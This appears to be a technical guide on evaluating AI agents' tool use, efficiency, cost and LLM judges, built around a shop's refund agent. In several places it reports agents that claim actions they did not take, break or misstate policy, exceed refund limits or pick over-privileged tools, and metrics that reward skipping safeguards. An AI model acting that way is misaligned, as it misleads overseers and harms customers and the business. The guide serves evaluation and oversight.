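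Comparing final states, even correctly, doesn't show how the agent reached them. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) had GPT-5 check the successful runs of three agents on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench. Between 27% and 78% of these runs, depending on the agent and the type of task, contained a violation, such as the agent breaking the policy, misstating it or claiming to have done something it hadn't. Many of these are errors in what the agent said rather than in its tool calls, and the rates include GPT-5's own mistakes as a judge. But the refund trace shows how such a violation can occur in a successful run, since the payment record looks the same whether or not the agent checked the policy.

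A company that has no test copy of its systems can ask a model to infer the final state from the trace. In *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026), the inferred state was correct after 92% of 50 sampled tool calls. Inference is a useful substitute in offline tests, but in production the company has its actual payment records and doesn't need to infer what they contain.

### Checking rules over the trace

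A rule can catch the missing policy check without a complete list of expected calls. If $a_t$ is the agent's call at step $t$, the shop can require that

$$a_t=\texttt{issue\_refund}\;\Rightarrow\;\text{there is an } s<t \text{ with } a_s=\texttt{check\_policy}.$$

Linear temporal logic (the "LTL" in Elkoussy and Perez's *AgentLTL*) is a formal language for rules of this kind. Code can check the rule on every trace, including live ones.

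As the shop's rule is written, an agent that checks the policy, learns that it forbids the refund and issues it anyway would pass. An agent that never issues refunds would also pass. The shop could require that, before the agent issues a refund, the policy check has succeeded and returned a result that permits that refund. It could also count separately the customers who were owed a refund and didn't get one.

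Rules also differ in how much they matter. *AgentPex*, the tool described in *Willful Disobedience* (2026), checks traces against rules taken from the agent's instructions. Of 58 traces in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a perfect score on τ²-Bench, 48 (83%) broke at least one procedural rule. One of the rules forbade writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message. The agent broke it in 128 of 140 traces, though doing so doesn't necessarily change the outcome. A single "rule violation rate" would give this violation the same weight as a refund without a policy check, so the shop should publish a rate for each serious rule.

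### Judging arguments without a reference

Live traffic has no reference calls, so a judge has to work out the correct arguments from the conversation and earlier tool results. *Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that judges tend to accept a value if the text in front of them states it, and to reject it otherwise. In one example, an agent correctly took a vehicle ID from a search result 8,560 characters long. The judges saw only the first 1,000 characters, which didn't include the ID, and all four rejected it.

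Ma and colleagues set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of all correct arguments, then compared acceptance rates by where each argument's value came from. On a benchmark with long tool results, the seven judges accepted correct values 56 to 81 percentage points less often when the source had been cut than when the value was visible. On another benchmark, where nothing was cut, the judges still accepted correct default values 14 to 51 points less often, even though the tool's description stated the default.

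A visible wrong value can also mislead a judge. When the judges could see a wrong value but not the correct one, all four in this test usually ranked the wrong value higher. The three that could take the full history as input separated right from wrong values almost perfectly when given it. The judges were small or specialised models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, so the effects may differ in size for frontier models. Even so, giving the judge the whole tool result, or at least the part that contains the value, is an easy precaution.

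When the full history is too long for the judge, Ma and colleagues have a separate model read it and write down the expected value and its source. This model never sees the agent's value, so that value can't bias it. When given this note, every judge in the hidden-source test distinguished right from wrong values almost perfectly. In the kettle example, the note would give the order number and £40, but it is better to use code to get both from the order record.

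### AgentJudgeBench

*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test of judges on tool use. It uses 3,808 generated workflows in 15 business areas, each with 8 to 19 available tools and an expected sequence of two to five calls. Every request had easy, medium and hard versions. The hard versions were vaguer, but the expected calls stayed the same. Five models acted as the agent and planned the calls without running them, and six judges scored the plans with and without seeing the expected calls.

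Code first scored each plan on four measures, from 0 to 1:

- **Tool selection** starts at 1 and loses a share for each missing or extra tool, ignoring repeats.
- **Parameter structure** checks the names of the parameters and ignores their values.
- **Sequence** is the position-by-position match.
- **Query coverage** is the share of expected tools that appear in the plan.

The refund trace would score 2/3, 1, 2/3 and 2/3. Each judge gave the same four scores but could use only 0, 0.5 or 1. If $p_m$ is the code's score on measure $m$ and $\ell_m$ is the judge's, their agreement on one plan is

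$$\text{agreement}=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{m=1}^{4}\big(1-|p_m-\ell_m|\big).$$

This measures how closely a judge matches a program, and it is generous. A judge that noticed nothing wrong with the refund trace and gave it full marks would get 75% agreement. The best possible judge would get only 87.5%, because it can't give a score of 2/3.

The table shows the published results, averaged over the five agents. The last row, derived from the agents' average scores, shows what a judge would get by giving every plan full marks.

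| Judge | Easy, no reference | Easy, with reference | Hard, no reference | Hard, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 90.6% | 92.3% | 78.3% | 82.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90.4% | 91.4% | 78.1% | 82.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.7% | 89.8% | 78.9% | 80.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.0% | 88.4% | 79.7% | 80.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 89.6% | 86.5% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.7% | 85.1% | 78.7% | 78.0% |
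| Full marks for everything | 88.9% | 88.9% | 75.5% | 75.5% |

Verma and colleagues found mainly that, without a reference, all six judges fall to 77–82% agreement on hard cases, whatever their size. But agreement ranged from 69% on the weakest agent's plans to 85% on the strongest's, while the choice of judge changed the average by less than two points. This may be because the judges did little better than giving every plan full marks. As the last row shows, they beat that baseline by only about three points on hard cases, and did not beat it on the strongest agent's plans. So 80% agreement here is weak evidence that a judge can find bad tool calls.

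This is partly due to the prompt, which told judges to prefer a score of 1 unless they saw a clear violation. When the researchers changed the default to 0.5, agreement on hard cases rose by 4.1 and 5.6 points for the two weakest agents, but by at most one point for the others. Rewriting may also have made some hard requests too vague for the expected calls to be the only right answer. Three models checked a sample of 198 rewrites, and at least one model judged that the expected calls no longer fitted 23% of the hard ones.

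A reference raised agreement by about two points on hard cases and lowered it by about as much on easy ones, so it made almost no difference on average. It helped QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS-120B most. It lowered overall agreement for two frontier judges, by 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.5 points for GPT-5.4. Most of the drop was in the sequence scores. Verma and colleagues think these judges rely on the reference instead of checking the plan. In one of their examples, a plan lacked the last of three steps, and Gemini gave it full marks for sequence with a reference but half marks without one.

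The judge isn't always wrong when it disagrees with the program. In another example, the agent made two independent calls in the opposite order from the reference and combined their results. The program gave it 1/3 for sequence and the judge gave it 1, which is surely more sensible. A person who reviewed 120 hard cases accepted 92.7% of the program's scores, but only 82.5% of those for parameters, and saw the program's scores before reviewing them. When the judges could see a reference, they agreed with the reviewer's verdicts 68% to 79% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B agreed most often and Gemini least often.

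Of the settings the researchers varied, the prompt's format had the largest effect. For one judge-agent pair, a structured rubric with a definition for each measure raised agreement by 4.8 to 6.5 points over a free-form prompt. For a second pair, it raised agreement by 3.9 points on easy cases but lowered it by 0.8 on hard ones. The rubric also included the program's rule of ignoring parameter values, so some of the gain may come from giving the judge the scoring rules. Turning the judge's reasoning on or off changed agreement by at most 0.3 points, and a panel of all six judges did no better than the best single judge.

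For the shop, the biggest gap is that neither the program nor the judges checked parameter values, so a £400 refund for the £40 kettle would have scored full marks for parameters.

### The right tool without the authority to use it

An agent can choose the right tool for a task without having the authority to use it. Suppose the shop lets its agent refund up to £50 and requires staff approval above that. A customer's £120 coffee machine arrives broken, and the agent checks the policy and refunds £120. The tool and arguments match what the customer was owed, so a judge that sees only the conversation and the list of tools has no reason to fail the call, even though the agent exceeded its authority. Code can check each call against the agent's permissions, and the payment system should enforce the same limit by blocking unauthorised refunds.

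A tool that an agent is permitted to use can still be a poor choice, because it may have more power than the task needs. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) gives the example of a task that can be completed with either a tool that edits a single record or one that edits the entire database. In simulations, *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found that many mainstream models chose the more powerful tool when a weaker one would do, or switched to it after a temporary failure. Labelling tools with their privilege level reduced early use of the more powerful ones in every model that showed this behavior at a measurable rate, while irrelevant labels in the same format did not.

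A company should therefore count unauthorised calls and needlessly powerful calls separately. For the second count, it has to decide whether an agent may use a more powerful tool after every weaker one has failed. It might allow this for reading a record but not for deleting one.

### When to use a reference, a rule or a judge

A reference is the best choice for prepared test cases with few acceptable solutions. The shop can list the necessary calls for each of its 300 test conversations, allowing harmless extra steps and any order where order doesn't matter. It can also compare the final records. It can then test every new version of the agent the same way, but not live traffic.

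Rules suit anything the agent must always or never do, and they work on live traffic. They can check that the agent checked the policy before giving a refund, kept to the £50 limit and matched the refund to the order price. Rules also suit most order numbers and amounts, which a judge may get wrong just because someone shortened its input.

A judge is the right choice when correctness depends on what the customer meant. A customer who writes "the kettle is useless" may want a refund, a replacement or instructions, and no rule can reliably determine whether the agent should have asked first. The judge should see the whole conversation, the available tools and the full tool results, and it should score the whole turn or session so that it can detect missing calls. Separate verdicts on tool choice, arguments and missing steps are more useful than one combined score.

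When a task needs both a code check and a judge, a failed code check should overrule the judge. In a benchmark by Vaghasiya and colleagues, a judge assesses matters such as communication only after the run has passed every required check of the system's state. The benchmark's verdicts matched those of human experts on 401 of 420 runs (95.5%). In the other 19, the benchmark failed runs that the experts passed. It passed none of the 55 runs that the experts failed, but with so few failures, the true rate of wrong passes could still be as high as about 5%.

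## Measuring agent efficiency

An agent that looks up the same order twice before making a correct refund has chosen the right tools but wasted a call. Efficiency metrics are meant to measure such waste. They range from a judge's verdict on a whole session to the total money spent, and an agent can do well on one and badly on another.

### One verdict on several requirements

Galileo's judge gives a single yes or no on whether the agent resolved a session fully, concisely and without wasted steps or questions. A "no" could mean the agent repeated a lookup, wrote three paragraphs where one would do, or never got the customer her refund. If the share of sessions judged efficient falls from 85% to 80%, the figure doesn't show whether more customers went without help. Asking the judge about each requirement separately would show this. Galileo's documentation for the metric includes no accuracy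 test, so a buyer has to run one.

DeepEval's *Step Efficiency* is narrower. A judge works out the user's task from the trace and scores the agent's path from 0 to 1, with a default pass mark of 0.5. An agent can take a short path and still miss the goal, so DeepEval recommends also running a task-completion metric.

### Matching an expected sequence

Microsoft's Task Navigation Efficiency uses code rather than a judge to compare the agent's calls with a predefined list of expected calls. It has three modes. Exact match requires the same calls in the same order, with no extras. In-order match requires every expected call in the right order but allows extra calls in between. Any-order match requires every expected call but allows extra calls and ignores the order.

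For the kettle, the expected calls are an order lookup, a policy check and a refund. The last column shows precision, where each expected call can match only once.

| Agent's calls | Exact | In order | Any order | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order, policy, refund | Pass | Pass | Pass | 3/3 |
| Order five times, policy, refund | Fail | Pass | Pass | 3/7 |
| Order, policy, refund, refund | Fail | Pass | Pass | 3/4 |
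| Order, refund, policy | Fail | Fail | Pass | 3/3 |
| Order, refund | Fail | Fail | Fail | 2/2 |

A pass in either of the last two modes is not evidence of efficiency, since an agent could make a hundred extra calls, including a second refund, and still pass. Microsoft's sample output shows a pass with a precision of 0.85, so some of the calls were not on the list. The evaluator reports precision and recall next to the verdict. A company that uses a lenient mode should publish both, because the agent in the last row would have perfect precision even though it skipped the policy check.

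### The shortest path is often unknown

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines efficiency as a ratio of steps:

$$\eta=\frac{L^{*}}{L}.$$

Here *L*\* is the number of actions in the shortest successful path and *L* is the number the agent took. A failed run scores 0. If the shortest path for the kettle has three calls and the agent makes four, the run scores 0.75.

*L*\* is hard to find because the shortest path can differ between sessions that look alike. If a customer forgets to give her order number, for example, the agent has to ask an extra question. For prepared tests, people can work out a path by hand. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) did this for 369 computer tasks, and even the best of the 16 agents it evaluated took significantly more steps than the human paths. But a person may not find the shortest path, so an agent may find a shorter one.

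Live traffic has no prepared paths. In *Beyond the Final Answer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) call the search for the best path intractable as the number of tools grows, so they have a judge read the final answer and everything the tools returned, then pick out the smallest set of results that the answer needs. The score is the share of all the results that are in that set. This works for any order of calls, but it can't detect a better route that the agent never tried. If the shop had a single tool that returned both the order and the policy, an agent that made two separate calls would still get a perfect score.

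Kim and colleagues score only runs that reached the right answer, which makes it hard to compare agents fairly. An agent that succeeds only on easy tasks may look efficient because those tasks take fewer steps. The fairest comparison uses only tasks that both agents solved, with their success rates reported separately.

Step counts are also a poor guide to time. In *ComponentBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computer interfaces, the fastest configuration used a mode whose median step count matched the human one, yet it took 3.7 times as long as a person. The slowest took 21.5 times as long. In one setup, Gemini 3 Flash passed 95.2% of tasks but only 56.1% within the number of steps a person took, even though one of its steps could include up to four actions.

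### Tokens, time and cost per success

Time and cost can be measured without defining an ideal path. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) recommends reporting the median time and the 95th percentile, which is the time within which 95% of runs finish. If the 95th percentile is 90 seconds for the shop's 10,000 monthly sessions, up to 500 sessions take longer, and these could easily go unnoticed if only the average were reported.

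For cost, the software counts tokens and multiplies by the provider's prices. Providers charge different rates for text that they have stored, or cached, from an earlier call, so Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, use

$$C=(I-R-W)\,p_I+R\,p_R+W\,p_W+O\,p_O,$$

where *I* is all input tokens, *R* the tokens read from the cache, *W* those written to it and *O* the output tokens. Each *p* is the matching price per token.

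A cheap run is no bargain if it usually fails. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, therefore divide the average cost of an attempt by the success rate:

| | Cheaper agent | Dearer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 80% | 95% |
| Cost per run | $0.40 | $0.57 |
| Cost per success | $0.50 | $0.60 |
| Cost per session, if staff fix each failure for $5 | $1.40 | $0.82 |

The cheaper agent wins on cost per success, but only because the formula gives failures no price beyond the wasted run. If a failure costs *H* to put right, the two agents cost the same per session when

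$$0.40+0.20H=0.57+0.05H,\qquad\text{so } H\approx \$1.13.$$

The more expensive agent is the better buy if a failure costs more than $1.13. Even a few minutes of staff time costs more than that, and an unnoticed wrong refund may cost far more.

Erol and colleagues interpret cost per success as the expected cost of retrying until an attempt works, which assumes that attempts are independent. Customer requests rarely fit that assumption, because an agent that misreads the policy on sale items will probably misread it again. The $0.50 correctly describes past spending ($4,000 for 8,000 successes), but it doesn't show what it would cost to help the other 2,000 customers.

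### Published comparisons of cost and accuracy

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) reports both cost and accuracy for 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks. On one set of scientific tasks, GPT-5 scored 30%, while o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost, so GPT-5 cost about 4.5 times as much as o4-mini per solved task. Higher reasoning effort, which uses more tokens, lowered accuracy in most of the comparisons.

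Srinivasan and Menzies reanalysed the leaderboard's logs and found that many of its trade-offs between cost and accuracy were uncertain. On 48 software tasks, the most accurate run cost $170.78. Another run cost $34.16 and solved seven fewer tasks, a difference that could be due to chance. If two runs disagree on *m* tasks and the same run solves all of them, the usual paired test gives a p-value of 2 × (1/2)ᵐ, which is below 0.05 only when *m* is at least six. In practice, each run solves some tasks that the other fails, so the gap has to be larger. For each of seven benchmarks, Srinivasan and Menzies listed the runs that were more accurate than every cheaper run. Of the 35 accuracy gains between neighbouring runs on these lists, 27 could not be distinguished from chance. The benchmarks had too few tasks to show whether the cheaper agents in those comparisons are as accurate.

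The published costs were sometimes wrong too. One run had a listed cost of $489.29 and a recalculated cost of $41.76, apparently because the software had counted cached tokens twice. Sixteen runs with OpenAI's o3 had listed costs five times what they would be at current prices, because the model's price had since fallen. A company that compares this year's agent with last year's should keep the token counts, including cached tokens, and recalculate both costs from one price list.

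The choice of test cases also affects cost estimates. The hardest software tasks cost 1.69 times as much per attempt as medium-difficulty ones, and agents failed them more often. An estimate of the total cost based only on medium-difficulty tasks was 20% too low, so a random sample of sessions is a better basis. These costs exclude human review.

### Efficiency judges compared with people

*What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested an efficiency judge on 59 traces from a research agent. People had marked 281 errors and attributed 119 of them at least partly to inefficiency. The judge, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4, caught 111 of the 119. The published rates imply that it also flagged 35 of the other 162 errors.

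The judge did much worse at scoring whole traces, agreeing with the human scorer on only 35.6% of them on a three-level scale. Jia and colleagues suspect that the judge lowered its scores for errors unrelated to efficiency. Yet its scores hardly changed between repeated runs (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.934, where 1 means perfect agreement).

The same paper reports 88.2% agreement on 17 traces from a data-analysis agent made by Snowflake, where most of the researchers work. But the judge's instructions for that test focused on whether the agent's database queries matched what the user wanted, so the result is weak evidence that the judge can measure efficiency.

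Kim and colleagues inserted unnecessary steps into clean traces and checked whether judges found them. With their method, the three strongest models labelled about 94% of steps correctly on one dataset, compared with 81% to 90% when given the plain trace. The method barely helped those models on a second dataset. Planted steps may also be easier to spot than the unnecessary steps agents take themselves. When four judges scored real runs of one small model, the model's average efficiency score ranged from 0.46 to 0.74 depending on the judge.

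Judges have become better at detecting loops, in which an agent repeats actions without making progress. In *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), experts labeled 1,302 runs by web agents. A judge using GPT-4o mini found between 17% and 59% of the loops, depending on how the researchers presented the final page. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested newer judges on 292 of these runs, and their F1 for loops was 84% to 90%. The newer language-model judges did worse at detecting unnecessary actions that could cause side effects, such as buying a product nobody asked for, which is a more serious kind of waste for a company. Their F1 for these actions was only 27% to 34%, though the test had just 19 such cases.

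### When a safeguard counts as waste

Efficiency metrics can penalise the steps that keep an agent safe. The kettle refund needs one call to look up the price in the order and another to issue the refund. If success only requires refunding the right amount to the right customer, the shortest successful path has two calls. An agent that also checks the policy makes three calls and scores 2/3, while one that skips the check scores 1.

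Judges can make the same mistake. DeepEval's judge takes the task to be what the user asked for and penalises any action not strictly required for it. The customer asked only for her money, so the judge could penalise the policy check. Kim and colleagues' method might count the policy text as unnecessary, because the statement "your refund has gone through" needs only the payment confirmation as support. Galileo's judge might treat "Shall I refund £40 to your card?" as a redundant question, although asking before an irreversible payment is often a sensible rule. *Willful Disobedience* lists both confirmations and post-action checks among the required steps that scoring by outcome alone overlooks.

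Cao and colleagues measured efficiency and compliance on the same customer-service runs. In the retail tasks, Kimi-K2-Thinking made the fewest tool calls but left out an average of 0.67 required actions per task, compared with 0.23 for each of the other two agents. Some of these omissions may come from tasks it never finished. In the airline tasks, Mistral-Large-3 was the fastest, at 26 seconds per task, and a GPT-5 judge gave it 0.89 out of 1 for efficiency, but it followed the airline's policy in only 36% of runs. The GPT-5 agent took 147 seconds per task and followed the policy in 84% of runs, though the judge was also GPT-5.

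The remedy is to decide which steps the agent may never drop and to give no credit for efficiency without them. Let *g* be 1 if the agent resolved the request and took every required step at the right point, and 0 otherwise. Let *L*ₛ be the shortest known path that includes the required steps. The score is then

$$E=g\cdot\min\!\left(1,\frac{L_s}{L}\right).$$

| Agent's calls | Ratio by outcome alone | Score with required steps |
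|---|---|---|
| Order, policy, refund | 2/3 | 1 |
| Order, order, policy, refund | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Order, refund | 1 | 0 |

Cao and colleagues applied the same kind of gate to success rates, and it reversed the ranking of two agents on the retail tasks. Mistral's success rate fell from 0.68 to 0.16, and Kimi's fell from 0.61 to 0.27.

A monthly average of *E* would still mix two different problems, since 0.9 could mean that every session wasted a little or that one in ten skipped a safeguard. The shop should report the share of sessions with *g* = 0 first, then the average efficiency of the rest.

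Microsoft's in-order mode can handle part of this gate. With the required calls as the expected list, it fails a refund made without a prior policy check, and precision then measures the extra calls. The mode also passes a double refund, so the shop needs a separate limit of one refund per order. If a judge scores efficiency, its rubric should list the required steps and specify that they never count as redundant.

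### Efficiency as compliance evidence

Neither of the shop's two claims is about efficiency, so an efficiency score is not evidence for either. The score belongs in a compliance file only if it supports a separate claim, such as a contractual limit on response time or a spending cap. Such claims are better stated as "95% of sessions finish within 60 seconds" or "no session makes more than 20 tool calls", because code can check these across all sessions. A judge's verdict that sessions were "efficient" is weaker evidence and is more useful for finding sessions to improve.

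Efficiency figures can also reveal missing safeguards, so an improvement deserves as much attention as a decline. Suppose the shop issues 3,000 refunds in March, each in its own session, and each requires at least three calls. The log should then show at least 9,000 calls. If it shows 8,700, the average has fallen to 2.9 calls per refund, which would look like progress to anyone who has tuned the agent to use fewer steps. But at least 300 required calls are missing. Every session must include the call that issues the refund, so each can lack at most two of the three, and at least 150 refunds went out without a required step.

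## Building a human-labelled reference set

The shop needs a reference set of cases labelled by people to measure how many unsupported statements an LLM judge misses. Code alone can't measure this, although it can count the refunds that went out without a policy check. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) criticises the common shortcut, in which experts label a convenience sample of unexplained size and the judge then replaces them if it agrees with them often enough. If the sample is just traces that someone happened to save, that agreement may not hold in production.

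### How many cases to draw

The cases should come from the population the claim covers, here every reply the agent sent in March, including replies in sessions that it escalated or customers abandoned. Replies from one session often share an error, so ten failures from ten sessions are more informative than ten from the same session.

Suppose the shop expects the judge's sensitivity to be near 90% and wants to know it to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. It needs about

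$$n=\frac{1.96^{2}\times 0.9\times 0.1}{0.05^{2}}\approx 138$$

true failures. Good replies don't count towards the 138, so the number of cases to label depends on the base rate:

| Base rate | Random cases needed to find about 138 failures |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,380 |
| 5% | 2,760 |
| 1% | 13,800 |

If 1% of sessions fail, the shop could label all 10,000 sessions in a month and still have only 100 failures.

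Published reference sets are often much smaller. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that work with images, checked one of its judges against 100 labelled runs, 90 passes and 10 failures. A judge that caught nine of the ten failures would have a measured sensitivity of 90%, but its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%.

Even a sample with no failures must be large to show that the failure rate is low. It takes 59 responses without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, and about 300 to show that it is below 1%. A 1% rate would still mean 200 bad replies in a month of 20,000. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 responses.

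### Finding enough rare failures

When failures are rare, the shop has to look for them where they are more likely and then correct for having done so. The obvious place to look is among the replies the judge flagged. Suppose the judge flagged 2,000 of March's 20,000 replies, and people label a random sample from each group:

| Judge's verdict | Replies in March | Labelled | Failures found | Estimated failures in March |
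|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 200 | 90 | 900 |
| Passed | 18,000 | 360 | 2 | 100 |

The judge's precision is 45%, because people found failures in 90 of the 200 labelled replies in the first row. Sensitivity uses both rows and needs reweighting, because each labelled reply stands for ten replies in the first row and 50 in the second. The 90 failures in the first row therefore represent 900, and the two in the second represent 100, so the judge caught an estimated 900 of 1,000 failures, or 90%. Without reweighting, the figure would be 98% (90 of 92).

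The 90% sensitivity estimate is also uncertain, because the estimate of 100 missed failures is based on only two replies. The 95% interval for missed failures is about 12 to 360, which puts sensitivity between 71% and 99%. To estimate sensitivity to within five percentage points, the shop would have to label about 2,200 of the passed replies, not many fewer than the 2,760 in a plain random sample. Sampling by verdict therefore reduces the labelling needed to measure precision much more than the labelling needed to measure sensitivity.

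A signal other than the judge's verdict helps more. The shop could run a script that flags replies stating amounts or times that don't appear in the trace, or look at replies that led to a complaint. Suppose the script flags 2,000 of the 18,000 passed replies, and these contain 80 of the 100 missed failures. Labelling 400 of the flagged replies and about 760 of the other 16,000 gives the same five-point margin with about half the labelling.

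*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest that estimates how often users see content that breaks the rules. Existing safety models give each item a risk score, and riskier items are more likely to enter the daily sample. A small constant keeps low-scoring items eligible. The estimate weights each item by the inverse of its chance of selection, so the risk scores affect the precision of the estimate but don't bias it.

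Reweighting works only if every case has a known chance of selection above zero. If a company runs several judges and labels only the cases that at least one of them flags, the failures they all miss can never enter the sample, and reweighting can't recover them. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested 14 language models as checkers of other models' output, and all 14 missed the same 26% of the invalid cases. The chance of selection shouldn't be tiny either, because a failure drawn with a chance of one in 1,000 counts as 1,000 failures and can change the estimate substantially.

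Choosing hard cases on purpose also changes the measured accuracy. *AURA-Eval* (2026) compared a panel of five judges with human labels on 84 cases about the safety of agents' actions. The panel matched the human label on 97% of the cases where all five judges agreed, but on only 63% of those where the judges were split. More than half the sample was split cases, so the panel matched 79% overall. If the judges were unanimous on nine in ten real cases, the same panel would match about 94%.

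### Planted and synthetic failures

The shop can also create failures by inserting unsupported statements into good replies, as in its validity test. One person could produce 138 in a few days, and the correct label is known in advance. But planted failures may be easier to spot than real ones. A person who invents an unsupported statement tends to write something plainly wrong, such as a 90-day refund period, whereas the agent's own guess of "three working days" sounds right. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes building realistic, rare and verifiable events as a research topic in itself.

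Pooling planted and real failures hides the difference in how well a judge catches each. If a judge catches 95 of 100 planted failures but only 24 of 40 real ones, its pooled sensitivity is 85%, but its sensitivity on real failures is 60%. I would report the two separately and use the planted set mainly as a minimum standard, since a judge that misses crude planted failures is unlikely to catch subtle ones. Planted cases also don't belong in the reweighting, because they were not part of March's traffic.

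People still need to check the inserted sentences, because one may turn out to have support elsewhere in the trace, and language models are poor at finding such mistakes. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested models as checkers of BLiMP, a set of paired sentences for testing grammar. The models agreed with the human majority on about 94% to 95% of pairs but found only 9% to 20% of the flawed ones, while a single person found 47%.

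### Writing the rubric

The rubric tells labellers what counts as a failure. Examples near the boundary are the most useful part, because nobody needs help with the obvious cases. For unsupported statements, the shop can turn its choices about arithmetic, customers' messages and tool results into pairs like these:

| Pass | Fail | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| "You have 18 days left to claim" (12 of 30 have passed) | "You have 20 days left to claim" | Arithmetic counts as support if it is correct |
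| "You reported that the kettle arrived cracked" | "The courier cracked your kettle" | A customer's message supports what she reported, not its cause |
| "I have submitted your refund" (the tool returned "pending") | "The money is in your account" | A tool result supports only the status it gives |
| "A colleague will look at this" (after an escalation) | "A colleague will call you today" | Every promise about timing needs a source |

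Labellers also need rules for unusual sessions. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) gives rules for customers who leave before the agent can act, transfers to a person, failed tool calls and sessions with several changes to the data. Labellers should also be able to report faults in the rubric. The annotation form in *TraceDance* (2026), a system that builds tests from real agent traces, has tags for ambiguous wording and for score levels that no response could reach.

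Arize's *How to measure human-LLM judge alignment* suggests testing the rubric on 30 to 50 representative cases, with several people labelling each one. The team then reviews the disagreements, revises the wording and tests it on new cases. Once the rubric is stable, the team should freeze the wording before labelling the main set.

### Labelling independently

At least two people who know the work should label each case independently. *ClawTrack* (2026), which scores agents step by step, used annotators with at least three years' professional experience in the relevant field. For the shop, these would be staff who handle refunds. The person who wrote the judge's prompt is a poor choice, because they may overlook the same problems they left out of the prompt.

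Labellers shouldn't see the judge's verdict, because it could sway them towards agreeing. They also shouldn't know how a case entered the sample, since someone who knows a reply was flagged will look harder for a fault. Flagged and passed cases should therefore be shuffled into one queue. Each labeller should have the full trace, including all tool results, even if the judge gets a shortened version. Otherwise the labellers and the judge will both miss whatever the software cut.

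The labellers also have to label some of the same cases. For *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate mobile phones, two people labelled 50 runs each, with none in common. The judge agreed closely with their labels, but nobody can tell how closely the two people would have agreed with each other.

### A published example

Im's reference set is small but unusually well documented. It covers 120 of 2,160 simulated customer-service sessions from the airline and retail parts of τ²-Bench. Im sampled by domain, by the safeguards in use and by how the automatic scorers had disagreed, and recorded weights that scale the sample back up to all 2,160. Im and a product manager at the same company answered three yes/no questions about each session. They saw the policy, the conversation and the agent's changes to the database, but not the scorers' verdicts or the benchmark's answer key.

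| Question | Agreement at first | After one meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent handle the request correctly? | 84% | Not relabelled |
| Did it comply with the policy? | 65% | 74% |
| Was it right to change the data, or to leave it alone? | 75% | Not relabelled |

Agreement on policy compliance was so low that the two labellers met to align their criteria, then each relabelled that question once, independently, under a procedure fixed in advance. Agreement rose, but partly because both now answered "compliant" more often, which made them more likely to agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, stayed at about 0.3. The rule they agreed on also changed what the label measures. It judges a session by its final state, so an agent like the shop's could skip the policy check and still be labelled compliant if the refund turned out to be allowed. A team that rewrites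 its rubric to raise agreement should check that the label still matches the claim it is meant to support.

After that, 62 of the 120 sessions still had at least one disagreement, and there were 80 disagreements in all. The two people settled all of them in a meeting, although they were allowed to leave cases unresolved. They wrote down a reason for each decision and kept the original labels. They also agreed on a new rule that a change the customer has fully confirmed still counts as the agent's task even if she then leaves, and they applied it to all seven sessions it affected.

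The weak point is the choice of labellers, because one of them, Im, also designed the study and built one of the scorers to be tested against the labels. But the records are public, so others can check the decisions.

### Cases on which competent people differ

Some disagreements between labellers are mistakes that they can resolve by looking again, but in others both answers are defensible. For example, an agent might write "your refund is on its way" after the payment tool has returned "pending". One careful labeller might read this as a fair paraphrase, and another as a claim that the money has already been sent.

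Teams usually discuss such cases until they agree on a single answer. DataRobot's *Judging judges* describes a team that labelled 807 answers by hand, 37.6% of them failures, and debated every edge case until it had a consistent rule, such as whether 3.9% is close enough to a correct answer of 3.8%. The effort was worthwhile because the company's earlier judges had given full credit to plausible explanations that the information was missing, which skewed results by 10% to 20%. But DataRobot doesn't report how often its labellers disagreed at first, so readers can't tell how many of the 807 labels were hard to decide.

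Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that forcing one label per case can lead a company to choose the wrong LLM judge. Suppose that 70 of 100 replies are clear and 30 could reasonably pass or fail, and that human raters who must give one label pass all 30. Judge A is right on every clear reply but fails the other 30 when it must give one label, so it agrees with the raters on 70% of replies. Judge B gets ten clear replies wrong but passes the 30, so it agrees on 90% and the company chooses it. Yet if raters and judges could mark every label they found defensible, judge A might match the raters on all 100 replies.

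Guerdan and colleagues call these marks "response sets", and compared judges by both methods on 11 rating tasks. In a task about toxic comments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first of eight models on forced choices. Mistral Small ranked seventh on forced choices but first on response sets, and Claude's decisions were 30% less consistent with people's decisions. These models are old, but the mechanism doesn't depend on which models are compared.

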